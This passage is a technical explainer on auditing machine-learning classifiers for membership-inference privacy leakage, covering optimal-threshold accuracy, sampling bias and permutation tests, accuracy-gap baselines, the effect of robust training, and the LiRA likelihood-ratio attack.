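The difference in the last bracket is the membership advantage, so the threshold that maximises the accuracy also maximises the advantage. At a threshold of 0.90, the accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.8. Some audit software reports the advantage, including TensorFlow Privacy and the toolkit documented in AI-SDC's *Source code for sacroml.metrics*, which both compute it from Yeom and colleagues' definition. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call the same quantity Youden's index and use it to choose the cutoff for a diagnosis.

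A threshold above every score labels every example a non-member and gives an accuracy of 50%. The optimal-threshold accuracy is therefore at least 50% for any data.

The advantage also has a geometric meaning. Let $F_{\text{mem}}(\zeta)$ be the share of members with a confidence below $\zeta$, and $F_{\text{non}}(\zeta)$ the same share for non-members. Then the TPR is $1 - F_{\text{mem}}(\zeta)$, the FPR is $1 - F_{\text{non}}(\zeta)$, and

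$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = F_{\text{non}}(\zeta) - F_{\text{mem}}(\zeta)$$

Each share rises from 0 to 1 when plotted against $\zeta$. The members' curve usually rises at higher $\zeta$ because members tend to have higher confidences. The highest advantage is the largest vertical gap between the curves. In the example, 80% of non-members and 20% of members have confidences below 0.90, so the gap at $\zeta = 0.90$ is 0.6.

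This gap is the one-sided, two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which statisticians have studied since the 1930s. "One-sided" means that only gaps in the expected direction count. Some programs also try the reverse rule, which calls a record a member if the model's confidence on it is low, and keep whichever rule does better. The result is then the two-sided statistic, which is larger on average when the model leaks no membership information.

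*Déjà Vu* (2018) used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to carry out an attack. The attacker takes the model's confidences on a set of images and checks which of two reference distributions they are closer to. For a single image, this is equivalent to setting a confidence threshold where the share of members the attack misses equals the share of non-members it labels as members. In the ten-record example, this threshold is again 0.90, with both error rates at 20%, but on other data it can differ from the most accurate threshold.

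### The ROC curve and total variation distance

An ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR, with one point for each threshold. Guessing gives the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A point's height above the diagonal is its TPR minus its FPR, so the optimal threshold is at the point highest above the diagonal. *ChatGPT-Enhanced ROC Analysis (CERA)* also describes the cutoff that Youden's index selects as this point. In the example, it is at an FPR of 0.2 and a TPR of 0.8.

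The AUC is the area under this curve, so it depends on all the thresholds. The ten records form 25 pairs of one member and one non-member, and the member has the higher confidence in 19 of them, so the AUC is 0.76. The same attack on the same records has an accuracy of 80%, so an auditor shouldn't compare one paper's AUC with another paper's accuracy.

Neither the optimal-threshold accuracy nor the AUC shows where on the ROC curve the attack succeeds. One model might give 10% of its members a confidence that no non-member reaches, while its other members' confidences have the same distribution as non-members'. Another model's ROC curve might run straight from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.6) and then straight to (1, 1). For both models, the best threshold is 55% accurate and the AUC is 0.55. But at a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker identifies about 11% of the first model's members and 1.2% of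 the second's.

The optimal threshold's advantage is also related to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. In *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, Azize and Basu (2024) study an attacker who knows the distribution of a training algorithm's output both with and without a particular record. They prove that the advantage of the best possible attack on that record equals the total variation distance between the two distributions. That attack divides the observed output's likelihood with the record by its likelihood without it, and answers "member" if the ratio is above 1.

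An attacker who may choose any set of scores as evidence of membership can reach an advantage equal to the total variation distance between the score distributions of members and non-members. A single threshold allows only sets of the form "this score or higher", so its advantage can be lower. The two advantages are equal if a higher score is always stronger evidence of membership. Jayaraman and colleagues' shopping model did not meet this condition, because some of its members were concentrated in a narrow band of small, non-zero losses.

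An auditor can't calculate the total variation distance directly from a sample. In the ten-record example, the set {0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60} separates members from non-members perfectly only because it lists the members' own values, so it would be useless on new records. A single threshold can't be fitted to the sample nearly as closely. The distance between possible outputs of a training algorithm is also hard to calculate. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) uses this distance as an upper limit on any attacker's advantage, but has to approximate it.

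### What the search finds when nothing leaks

Any accuracy measured on a sample has some sampling error. For a threshold fixed in advance, the standard error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n} + \frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m}}$$

With 1,000 records in each group, a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.40, the accuracy is 65% with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 63% to 67%. Sampling error also matters when an attack appears to fail. *Image Captions are Natural Prompts for Training Data Synthesis* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) claims "complete immunity" to membership inference for its method of training classifiers on synthetic images, because an attack was 50% accurate. Even with 1,000 records in each group, a measured accuracy of 50% would be compatible with a true accuracy of 52%.

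At a fixed threshold, the accuracy measured on a sample is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors average out. Choosing the threshold that happens to do best on that sample makes the measured accuracy too high on average. This bias is easiest to calculate when the model leaks nothing.

If the model treats members and non-members alike, all 252 orderings of the example's five members and five non-members in the sorted list are equally likely. The sorted list can be drawn as a path that goes up one step for each member and down one step for each non-member. Its height is the lead in the table above. The best advantage is the path's highest point divided by five. In the example, the path reaches 3, which gives 0.6.

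Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary*, set out the classical way to count the paths that reach a given height $r$. Take any such path and reverse every step after it first gets to $r$. The path now ends at $2r$ instead of 0. Each path that ends at $2r$ comes from exactly one original path, so the two kinds are equally numerous. With $n$ records in each group, this gives

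$$\Pr\left[\text{advantage} \ge \frac{r}{n}\right] = \binom{2n}{n-r} \Big/ \binom{2n}{n}$$

For the ten records, $n = 5$ and $r = 3$, so the probability is 45/252, or 18%. A model that leaks nothing would therefore produce an accuracy of 80% or more in about one audit in six. The average accuracy over all 252 orderings is 65%. A real audit needs far more than ten records.

For large groups, the probability that the advantage is at least $x$ approaches $e^{-nx^2}$. Integrating this over $x$ gives an average advantage of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\pi/n}$, and therefore an average accuracy of

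$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{\pi/n}$$

Setting $e^{-nx^2}$ to 0.05 gives $x = \sqrt{\ln 20/n}$, the advantage that a model with no leakage would reach in only 5% of audits. The table converts both to accuracies.

| Records in each group | Average accuracy with no leakage | Accuracy needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.4% | 58.7% |
| 1,000 | 51.4% | 52.7% |
| 10,000 | 50.4% | 50.9% |

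The approximation is slightly high for small groups. The exact average with 100 records in each group is 54.2%. A program that also tries the reverse rule needs an accuracy of about 53.0% with 1,000 records in each group.

For groups of different sizes, *Finite sampling inequalities* (2015) scales the gap by $\sqrt{nm/(n+m)}$, which means replacing $n$ in the formulas above with $2nm/(n+m)$, a value closer to the size of the smaller group. Song and colleagues tested face recognition models on 1,900 training photographs and 514 others, equivalent to about 809 in each group. At that size, accuracy would average 51.6% for a model with no leakage and would need to reach 53.0% to be significant. They measured 55.9% for an ordinary model, well above both.

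These figures support Sablayrolles and colleagues' remark that a single threshold can't overfit much, if the auditor has thousands of records. But suppose an auditor has 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, divided evenly into 100 classes, and picks the best threshold for each class in hindsight. Each threshold is fitted to only 100 records from each group, so the average accuracy with no leakage is again about 54%. Trying several scores and reporting the best one also adds to the bias.

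Medical researchers have measured the same effect on real data. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew samples of various sizes from a large database, chose the best cutoff for each sample, and compared the resulting accuracy estimates with those for a cutoff of 8 or higher in the whole database. With 100 participants, the chosen cutoffs overstated sensitivity (the TPR) by 6.4 percentage points on average. The excess fell to 4.9 points with 200 participants, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. The estimates of specificity, which is $1 - \text{FPR}$, stayed within one point of the whole-database value. The average of sensitivity and specificity was therefore about 3.5 points too high in the smallest samples. The questionnaire does detect depression, so the bias also affects tests that work.

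### Correcting for the search

The simplest correction is to choose the threshold on one half of the records and measure the accuracy on the other half. With no leakage, the expected accuracy is exactly 50%, and individual results can fall below it. The measurement uses a smaller sample, so an auditor who starts with 1,000 records in each group and measures on 500 from each needs about 52.6% for significance, almost the same as with the hindsight threshold on all the records. The split does little to help detect leakage, but it gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen threshold's accuracy. The auditor can use all the data by swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

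A permutation test keeps the hindsight threshold and estimates how much of the result chance could explain. The auditor shuffles the "member" and "non-member" labels among the records without changing the scores, then repeats the whole search. After 999 shuffles, the auditor counts those that matched or beat the real accuracy, adds one, and divides by 1,000 to get the p-value. The test remains valid with ties, and it covers more elaborate searches as long as every shuffle repeats all the steps, including any choice between scores. For class thresholds, the auditor should shuffle within each class. If the clinic's data has several files for each patient, the auditor should keep each patient's files together when shuffling, since they aren't independent.

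With a single threshold and no ties, the auditor can skip the shuffling and count the orderings exactly. For unequal groups, Cui and colleagues do this with a recursion. Let $A_{i,j}$ be the number of ways to pass $i$ members and $j$ non-members without the advantage ever reaching the observed value. Each is the sum of two earlier entries,

$$A_{i,j} = A_{i-1,j} + A_{i,j-1}$$

starting from $A_{0,0} = 1$ and set to zero wherever $i/n - j/m$ reaches the observed advantage. Dividing the last entry, $A_{n,m}$, by the total number of orderings gives the probability of a smaller advantage. For groups of 100 and 80, they find that an advantage of 0.12 or more occurs 26% of the time by chance. An auditor with those groups who measured an accuracy of 56% would have no good evidence of leakage.

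A small p-value shows that the scores of the two groups differ, but not that training caused the difference. If the non-members are newer patients, for instance, the model might be less confident about them for that reason alone.

Splitting and shuffling both concern a single finished model. Training the same model again, with a different random starting point or a different sample of patients, can change how much it leaks. Suppose an auditor trains five models in the same way and measures accuracies of 57%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 63%. The mean is 60% and the standard deviation is 2.2 points. With only five models, a 95% interval for the training method's mean accuracy runs from about 57% to 63%, and one for the accuracy of the next model runs from about 53% to 67%. A developer comparing training methods needs the interval for the mean, but one about to release a particular model should test that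 model.

Averaging over retrained models doesn't remove the bias from searching for the best threshold, because the search inflates every model's accuracy. If 100 models with no leakage were each tested on 100 members and 100 non-members, using the threshold that maximized accuracy on those same records, their average accuracy would be about 54%. The confidence interval would be narrow, so the result could be mistaken for evidence of leakage. The auditor should choose each threshold on separate records before averaging.

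### Is hindsight a fair worst case?

Song and colleagues deliberately choose the threshold in hindsight to evaluate the "worst case inference risks". There is some justification for this, since an audit that relied on the attacker choosing a bad threshold would be a poor basis for releasing a model, and the auditor can't know how good the attacker's shadow models will be. With 10,000 records in each group, searching for the best threshold adds at most a few tenths of a percentage point to the measured accuracy on average, a small error to accept if it means the auditor doesn't have to guess how well the attacker will choose.

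The defence is much weaker for small groups, because most of the excess is then noise that no attacker could exploit on other records. This noise also distorts comparisons between models tested on different numbers of records. If an auditor tested two models that leak nothing, one on 100 records per group and the other on 10,000, the optimal-threshold accuracy would average 54.4% for the first and 50.4% for the second, and a reader might well conclude that the second was more private.

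Choosing the threshold in hindsight is also riskier for results at a low false positive rate. If the non-member at 0.98 in the ten-record example had a confidence of 0.94 instead, the best accuracy would still be 80%, but an attacker who tolerated no false positives would catch three of the five members instead of one. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) studied this problem in LiRA, an attack by Carlini and colleagues that compares a record's score with its scores under shadow models. It calls a threshold "optimistic" if the auditor computes it from the target's own outputs to achieve a chosen false positive rate. These thresholds varied between target models, especially at very low false positive rates. A real attacker who borrows a threshold from another model may therefore get quite different error rates from those in the audit.

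Even with unlimited data, the optimal-threshold accuracy is a worst case only over the choice of threshold. An attacker could exceed the accuracy of the best threshold on the loss by using a better score, such as the one that Suri and colleagues computed from a model's weights. An auditor can reasonably report the optimal-threshold accuracy as the worst case for a named score if the report also gives the number of records in each group and the accuracy that the same search would find with no leakage.

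## Reading the score: overfitting and comparisons between training methods

An attack accuracy of 60% at the optimal threshold, measured on thousands of records, is well above chance, but the figure alone doesn't show how much the attacker gained from the model's confidences. An auditor can predict part of the result from the model's accuracy on its training data and on fresh data, and should calculate that part first.

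### The correct-classification baseline

The baseline in Song and Mittal's comparison ignores confidence and calls a record a member whenever the model predicts its label correctly. The TPR of this attack is the model's accuracy on its training data, $a_{\text{train}}$, and the FPR is its accuracy on fresh data, $a_{\text{test}}$. The attack's accuracy is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}})$$

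Suppose the clinic's model is right for 95% of the patients in its training set and 75% of other patients. The baseline is 60%. If the best confidence threshold also reaches 60%, the attacker does no better with the confidences than by knowing only whether each prediction is right.

Yeom and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Take any loss that lies between 0 and some limit $B$, and let the attacker call a record a non-member with probability $\ell/B$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on it. The TPR is then one minus the average training loss divided by $B$, and the FPR is one minus the average loss on fresh data divided by $B$. Subtracting gives

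$$\text{Adv} = \frac{\text{average loss on fresh data} - \text{average training loss}}{B}$$

The numerator is the generalization gap measured in loss. The 0–1 loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error, so $B = 1$ and the attack becomes the baseline, whose membership advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it unless the attacker caps the loss.

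The theorem gives the advantage of one attack and doesn't limit the advantage of others. A large gap guarantees leakage, but a model with a small gap can still leak. To prove this, Yeom and colleagues designed a malicious training algorithm. Its models generalize almost as well as those of the algorithm it replaces, but an attacker can tell from their outputs exactly which records were members. When they implemented it for image classifiers, the attacker recovered membership regardless of the gap's size, and the models lost very little accuracy.

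Bentley, Gibney and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics*, worked out when the baseline is the best an attacker can do. Suppose that a share $q$ of the records are members, and that the attacker knows only $q$, the two accuracies and whether the model classified the record correctly. The highest accuracy this attacker can expect is

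$$\max\{\,q,\;\; 1-q,\;\; q\,a_{\text{train}} + (1-q)(1-a_{\text{test}})\,\}$$

The first two entries are the accuracies of always answering "member" and always answering "non-member". With equal numbers of members and non-members, the third entry is the baseline. If only one in ten records is a member, the third entry for the clinic's model is 32%, while always answering "non-member" is 90% accurate.

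Bentley and colleagues also compared the baseline with the published precision of Shokri and colleagues' shadow-model attack. For equal groups, the baseline's precision is $a_{\text{train}}/(a_{\text{train}}+a_{\text{test}})$. On the census-income model it was 50.2%, against 50.3% for the shadow-model attack, so the shadow models added almost nothing. The shopping models show a different pattern:

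| Shopping styles the model distinguishes | Baseline precision | Shadow-model precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 59.1% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 60.3% | 93.5% |

When the number of styles increased from 20 to 50, the baseline rose by 3 points and the shadow-model attack rose by 27. The accuracy gap therefore explains most of the leakage from models with few labels, but only a small part of the leakage from models with many labels.

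The best confidence threshold usually beats the baseline but isn't guaranteed to, so an auditor should report results for both. With two labels, a threshold of 0.5 on the model's confidence in the correct label reproduces the baseline, apart from ties. With more labels, a model can classify one record correctly with a confidence of 0.40 in the correct label and misclassify another with a confidence of 0.45 in the correct label. No single threshold can then label the first a member and the second a non-member, as the baseline does.

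### Training against adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Developers can make a model more resistant to such examples by training it on them. Song and colleagues asked whether this robust training also makes members easier to detect.

For CIFAR-10 they used a large image network, with the training images as members and the test images as non-members. They compared normal training with three robust methods, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255:

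- The worst-case method trains only on altered images, which it finds by repeatedly nudging each training image in the direction that raises its loss.
- The penalty method is similar but replaces the fixed limit on the changes with a penalty for larger ones.
- The output-difference method trains on the original images and also penalizes the model if its output changes when the image does.

The table gives the best threshold accuracy for confidence on original images and for confidence on images the attacker has altered. The baselines follow from the published accuracies.

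| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Baseline | Threshold, original images | Threshold, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 95.0% | 52.5% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Worst-case | 99.99% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Penalty | 100% | 90.1% | 55.0% | 67.2% | 64.2% |
| Output-difference | 99.5% | 88.0% | 55.8% | 61.2% | 67.1% |

Worst-case training raised the threshold attack's accuracy from 57.43% to 74.89%, while the baseline's accuracy rose by only 4 points. Membership advantage rose by 35 points, of which the wider gap between training and test accuracy accounts for about 8. The rest came from differences in confidence that those two accuracies don't measure. Chance can't explain a difference this large between two networks, although Song and colleagues give one figure per method and no spread over repeated training runs.

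The results also show that a ranking can depend heavily on the score. The output-difference method looks clearly more private than the penalty method on original images, but less private on altered ones. An attacker who picks the better score for each model gets about 67% against both.

Song and colleagues explain the extra leakage by what robust training optimizes. Normal training lowers the average loss on the training images themselves. Worst-case training lowers the average of the highest loss within a small region around each image:

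$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x' - x_i\| \le \rho} \ell(\theta, (x', y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image with label $y_i$, $x'$ is an altered version of it, and $\rho$ is the largest change allowed. The developer wants the model to be stable around every image, but training enforces stability only around the training images. The network that Song and colleagues tested withstood the alterations on 96% of its training images but only 47% of the test images. Fitting a whole region around each training image also requires giving that image more influence over the network's weights.

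To test the second part of this explanation, they left out ten training images, one from each class, retrained the network and recorded how much its confidence on those images changed. They did this six times, for a total of 60 images. The changes were larger for the robust network than for the normal one, as the explanation predicts.

A further experiment separates this effect from ordinary overfitting. Song and colleagues varied the share of the training set that received worst-case training and trained normally on the rest. The threshold attack's accuracy was 67.2% with half the images under worst-case training, 71.1% with three quarters, and 74.9% with all of them. The baseline stayed between 56% and 57%, so an auditor who watched only the accuracy gap would have missed the increase. Allowing larger alterations also raised leakage, from 64.5% at 2 steps to 69.4% at 4 and 74.9% at 8, but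 test accuracy also fell in that comparison.

Robust training doesn't always increase leakage. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Song and colleagues tried three training methods that come with a proof of robustness. The threshold accuracies were 50.6%, 50.8% and 52.1%, all below the 57.1% for normal training. With groups of this size, searching for a threshold would give 50.3% on average even for a model that leaks nothing, so 50.6% could be chance. The robust networks had also learned their training data poorly, with training accuracies between 75% and 90%. When Song and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 training set to a fifth so that a network could fit it, one of the provable methods raised the threshold accuracy from 71.5% to as much as 78.0%. They leave open whether robustness and privacy must conflict, because a method whose robustness carried over to new images might not leak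 more.

### A correlation and a theorem

He et al. studied the same question over a finer range of robustness. They trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, limiting either the change to any single colour value or the total change to the image. They used 11 limits of the first kind and 13 of the second for each dataset, giving 48 settings in total. All 48 had the same number of training steps, batch size and learning-rate schedule.

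Their measure of robustness, the "robustified intensity", is based on gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. At regular points in training, they divide the largest gradient in robust training by the largest in normal training, then combine these ratios into one number for the run. The optimal-threshold accuracy rose with this number on both datasets and for both kinds of limit.

He and colleagues judged the correlation from plots with fitted curves. In the same experiments, the gap between training and test accuracy also rose with the intensity. Robust training may therefore leak more because it overfits more, or it may have an additional effect like the one Song and colleagues found. Subtracting each network's baseline would have helped to separate these two explanations.

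He and colleagues also offer a theorem, which needs separate treatment because it doesn't follow from the measurements. It states that robust training satisfies differential privacy with

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{2LI}{Nb}\sqrt{2T\ln\frac{N}{\delta'}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\delta'}{N}$$

where $I$ is the robustified intensity, $L$ summarizes the largest gradients in normal training, $N$ is the number of training records, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\delta'$ is a small number that the analyst chooses. The remaining quantity, $b$, is the scale of the random noise in the gradients. Changing one record shifts the average gradient by at most $2LI/N$, and the noise hides a shift that is small compared with $b$. A higher intensity means a higher $\varepsilon$, and so a weaker guarantee.

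The noise in this argument comes from using a random batch of records at each step, not from noise that a developer adds. He and colleagues assume that it follows a Laplace distribution, and they support this with histograms of ten million noise values from normal training. But a good fit to a histogram is not enough for differential privacy, which has to hold for every possible outcome. A finite training set has only finitely many batches, so from given weights the gradient can take only finitely many values. Changing one record can produce values that were impossible before. The proof requires $\delta$ to be zero at each step, and no finite $\varepsilon$ covers those new values when it is.

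The comparison between normal and robust training also depends on $b$ being the same for both. If robust training makes the noise larger along with the gradients, $\varepsilon$ might not rise. The histograms don't show whether this happens, because He and colleagues rescaled the noise to a standard size before plotting it. Even if every assumption held, a higher $\varepsilon$ would only raise an upper limit on leakage, and the actual leakage could stay the same. The attack measurements are better evidence than $\varepsilon$ that robust training leaks more.

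### Models trained on synthetic images

Lei and colleagues used the measure to support training classifiers on synthetic images. In their method, one AI model captions each real photograph, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion, makes new images from the caption and the class name. The classifier learns only from the generated images. The attack was 58% accurate against a classifier trained on real photographs and 50% accurate against one trained on the synthetic images. It was also 50% accurate when the generator received only the class name.

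In all three tests, the "members" were the real photographs. The classifiers trained on synthetic images were not trained on these photographs, so training could not directly make them more confident on them than on the test photographs. The tests are useful for checking whether the captions carry enough detail to expose the original photographs, but they don't measure how much the classifier leaks about its own training records. To measure that, the auditor would have to count the generated training images as members and fresh images from the same generator as non-members.

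The test doesn't cover the people in the generator's own training data, who are another separate group. Lei and colleagues also don't say which of their three datasets they attacked, so a reader can't calculate the baseline for the 58%. Their method also reduced test accuracy on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 79.6% with real images to 54.1% with the same number of synthetic ones.

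### What drives the score

In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started from a standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and changed one part of the process at a time. Their confidence attack sets a separate threshold for each class. The table gives the attack's accuracy with thresholds chosen in hindsight, beside baselines calculated from the models' accuracies.

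| Setting | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Baseline | Confidence thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100.0% | 62.3% | 68.8% | 81.9% |
| Same images in 20 broader classes | 100.0% | 74.6% | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| 10% of training labels wrong | 100.0% | 49.5% | 75.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 instead of CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 89.1% | 55.5% | 66.2% |
| Small four-layer network | 64.1% | 47.8% | 58.1% | 65.1% |
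| Training with DP-SGD | 95.7% | 67.7% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Swin transformer, pre-trained | 98.9% | 85.3% | 56.8% | 67.8% |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained | 100.0% | 81.5% | 59.3% | 58.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the generalization gap is a consistent indicator of vulnerability, and the first four rows support this conclusion. The threshold accuracy varies by 21 points across these rows, but it always exceeds the baseline by about 11 to 13 points. Wrong labels make a model more vulnerable because it can fit them only by memorizing individual records, which doesn't help it with new records.

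The lead is smaller for the four-layer network, which never fitted its training data well, and for the model trained with DP-SGD, a method that caps each record's influence and adds noise. Chen and colleagues don't report the DP-SGD model's $\varepsilon$, so the result can't be compared with a formal guarantee. A second table also gives the attack's accuracy as 68.1% instead of 70.3%.

In the last row, the thresholds did slightly worse than the baseline. For that row, Chen and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-100. They attribute the weak signal to the small weight changes in this second stage. The network's average loss on test images was only 0.25, against 1.86 for the same design trained from scratch, so members and non-members had much more similar losses even though the accuracy gap was still 18.5 points. Pre-training alone doesn't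 explain the result, because the Swin transformer had also been pre-trained on ImageNet and the thresholds beat the baseline by 11 points on that model.

The pre-trained ResNet-50 wasn't private either, since an attack that predicts a threshold for each image from the model's outputs on known non-members was 72.6% accurate against it. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues compared two methods of machine unlearning, which try to remove the influence of chosen records from a finished model, and found that which method looked better depended on the attack. A developer who compares training methods with a single attack could likewise get a ranking that a different attack would reverse.

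Some of these figures would also be lower for a real attacker. When the thresholds were learned from shadow models, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 80.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.2% to 60.7% on CIFAR-10. Fitting many thresholds in hindsight biases accuracy upward, which may explain part of the difference.

How much a model leaks also depends on the type of classifier. Most classifiers learn only how likely each label is for a given input, while a generative classifier also learns how likely the input itself is. Makroo, Kasa and colleagues compared the two types on nine text datasets in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling P(x)* and found that fully generative classifiers leaked the most. A plausible reason is that training raises the probability of a member's text as well as its label, which gives the attacker a second signal.

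### What to hold fixed

A developer who wants to know whether a new training method leaks less has to keep everything else that affects the score the same.

When two training methods are compared, both models should have the same members and non-members. The size of the training set matters as well as its content. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the attack was 57.4% accurate against a normally trained network that used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and 71.5% accurate against a smaller network trained normally on 10,000. That difference is almost as large as the effect of worst-case training, even though the training method did not change.

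The baseline can change with training length. After 100 passes over the data, Chen and colleagues' standard network had a training accuracy of 71% and a test accuracy of 49%, for a baseline of 61%. After 110 passes, the accuracies were 99% and 62%, and the baseline was 69%. A developer who stopped one method at 100 passes and another at 110 could mistake this difference in baseline for an effect of the method. The comparison should use the same number of passes or the same stopping rule for both methods, and the report should say which.

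Developers often augment their training data with randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, which tends to reduce overfitting. On real photographs in 100 ImageNet classes, Lei and colleagues reached a test accuracy of 83.3%, while an earlier study with stronger augmentation and a different learning-rate schedule reached 87.4%. If both networks fitted their training data perfectly, this gap alone would change the baseline by 2 points. Lei and colleagues left the earlier results out of their accuracy comparison because the training recipes differed.

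A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Developers can adjust calibration after training by dividing the raw outputs $z_k$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. The predicted labels stay the same, but for $T$ above 1 the probabilities move closer together. Song and colleagues found that raising the temperature made the threshold attack less accurate against robust face and clothing classifiers.

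With two labels, this adjustment can't change the optimal-threshold accuracy, apart from rounding, because it keeps the records in the same order. With three or more labels, the order can change. Suppose the raw outputs are 4, 0 and 0 for one record and 4, 1 and −10 for another, with the correct label first. At $T = 1$, the confidences are 0.965 and 0.953. At $T = 4$, they are 0.576 and 0.666, so the second record now ranks higher. An attacker who sees all the probabilities and knows $T$ can undo the change by raising each probability to the power $T$ and rescaling them to sum to one. The auditor should therefore compare models at the same temperature, preferably before any adjustment, since the adjustment may be a defence that only seems to work.

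**Test accuracy.** Comparisons of leakage need to account for test accuracy, because a model that gives every record the same output leaks nothing but is useless. When Song and colleagues added a technique to help robustness carry over to new images, the threshold attack's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 58.3% to 51.2%, but test accuracy also fell, from 90.9% to 87.0%. A developer can tune the training methods being compared to the same test accuracy before measuring leakage, or train each at several settings and plot leakage against test accuracy. Lower leakage doesn't always come with lower test accuracy. Chen and colleagues' DP-SGD network leaked less than the standard one and was 5 percentage points more accurate on test images.

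## Finding the individual records most at risk

Suppose the clinic trains its model on 10,000 patients' files, and an attacker can identify 100 of those patients with certainty but learns nothing about the other 9,900. The attacker does best by answering "member" for the 100 and "non-member" for everyone else. The TPR is then 1% and the FPR is zero, so the accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.505$$

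The attacker has exposed 100 people with HIV, but the attack's accuracy in the audit is only 50.5%. With 10,000 records in each group, an attack on a model that leaks nothing would reach 50.5% or more in about 37% of audits, so the auditor would have no reason to look further.

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both are 50.05% accurate overall, but only the first would be useful to an insurer.

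### Why one threshold misses them

A single confidence threshold would probably not find those 100 patients. The model can be more confident on easy non-members than on hard members, as with the typical and unusual patient files, so a threshold low enough to catch the hard members also flags many easy non-members.

To measure this problem, Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 25,000 images, used another 25,000 as non-members, and applied the common loss threshold, which was about 60% accurate. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, although the attack treats these as the most likely members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack's accuracy came largely from identifying non-members, which does no harm to people whose images were in the training set. At every FPR below 20%, it found no more members than guessing would.

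In one experiment, researchers trained 1,024 models on random subsets of an image dataset and recorded each image's loss in the models that had trained on it and in those that had not. Images differed both in how badly models did on them without training and in how well models could fit them with training. An odd image that is easy to fit has a high loss in models that did not train on it and a very low loss in those that did, so a threshold chosen for that image would separate the two groups almost perfectly. Setting a separate threshold for each class doesn't solve the problem, because each class contains both easy and hard images. In this experiment, class thresholds improved neither the attack's accuracy nor its true positive rate at low false positive rates.

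### The true positive rate at a low false positive rate

Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the FPR at a very low value, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the TPR there. An attacker who guesses has a TPR equal to the FPR, so the FPR is the baseline. In the clinic example, an attacker who tolerates an FPR of 0.1% finds the 100 exposed patients and about ten others by luck. The TPR is 1.1%, eleven times what guessing would give, even though the attack's average accuracy seemed no better than chance.

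They also recommend plotting the whole ROC curve with logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, everything below an FPR of 1% occupies only the first hundredth of the plot's width.

This measure makes sense because the two kinds of error affect an attacker differently. An attacker who misses a member can try the next person, but one who often misidentifies people as members learns nothing usable. Ye and colleagues add that differential privacy constrains both kinds of error, so an attack that misses very few members is also informative, even if its FPR is not low. An auditor who publishes the whole curve covers both cases.

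Measuring an attack's performance at a low false positive rate (FPR) requires many non-members. With 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows one false positive, and measuring an FPR of 0.001% requires at least 100,000. Even with 10,000 non-members, a measured FPR of 0.1% is based on only ten false positives, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

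LiRA, the attack that Carlini and colleagues designed for this measure, compares the target model's confidence on a record with the confidence of similar models on the same record.

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of data like the target's, so that half of them train on the record and half don't.
2. Query every shadow model with the record and transform each confidence $p$ to $\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
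3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the models that trained on the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and another to the values from the models that didn't, with $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$.
4. Query the target, transform its confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve:

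$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}\!\left(\phi(p);\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2\right)}{\mathcal{N}\!\left(\phi(p);\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2\right)}$$

5. Call the record a member if $\Lambda$ is above a threshold.

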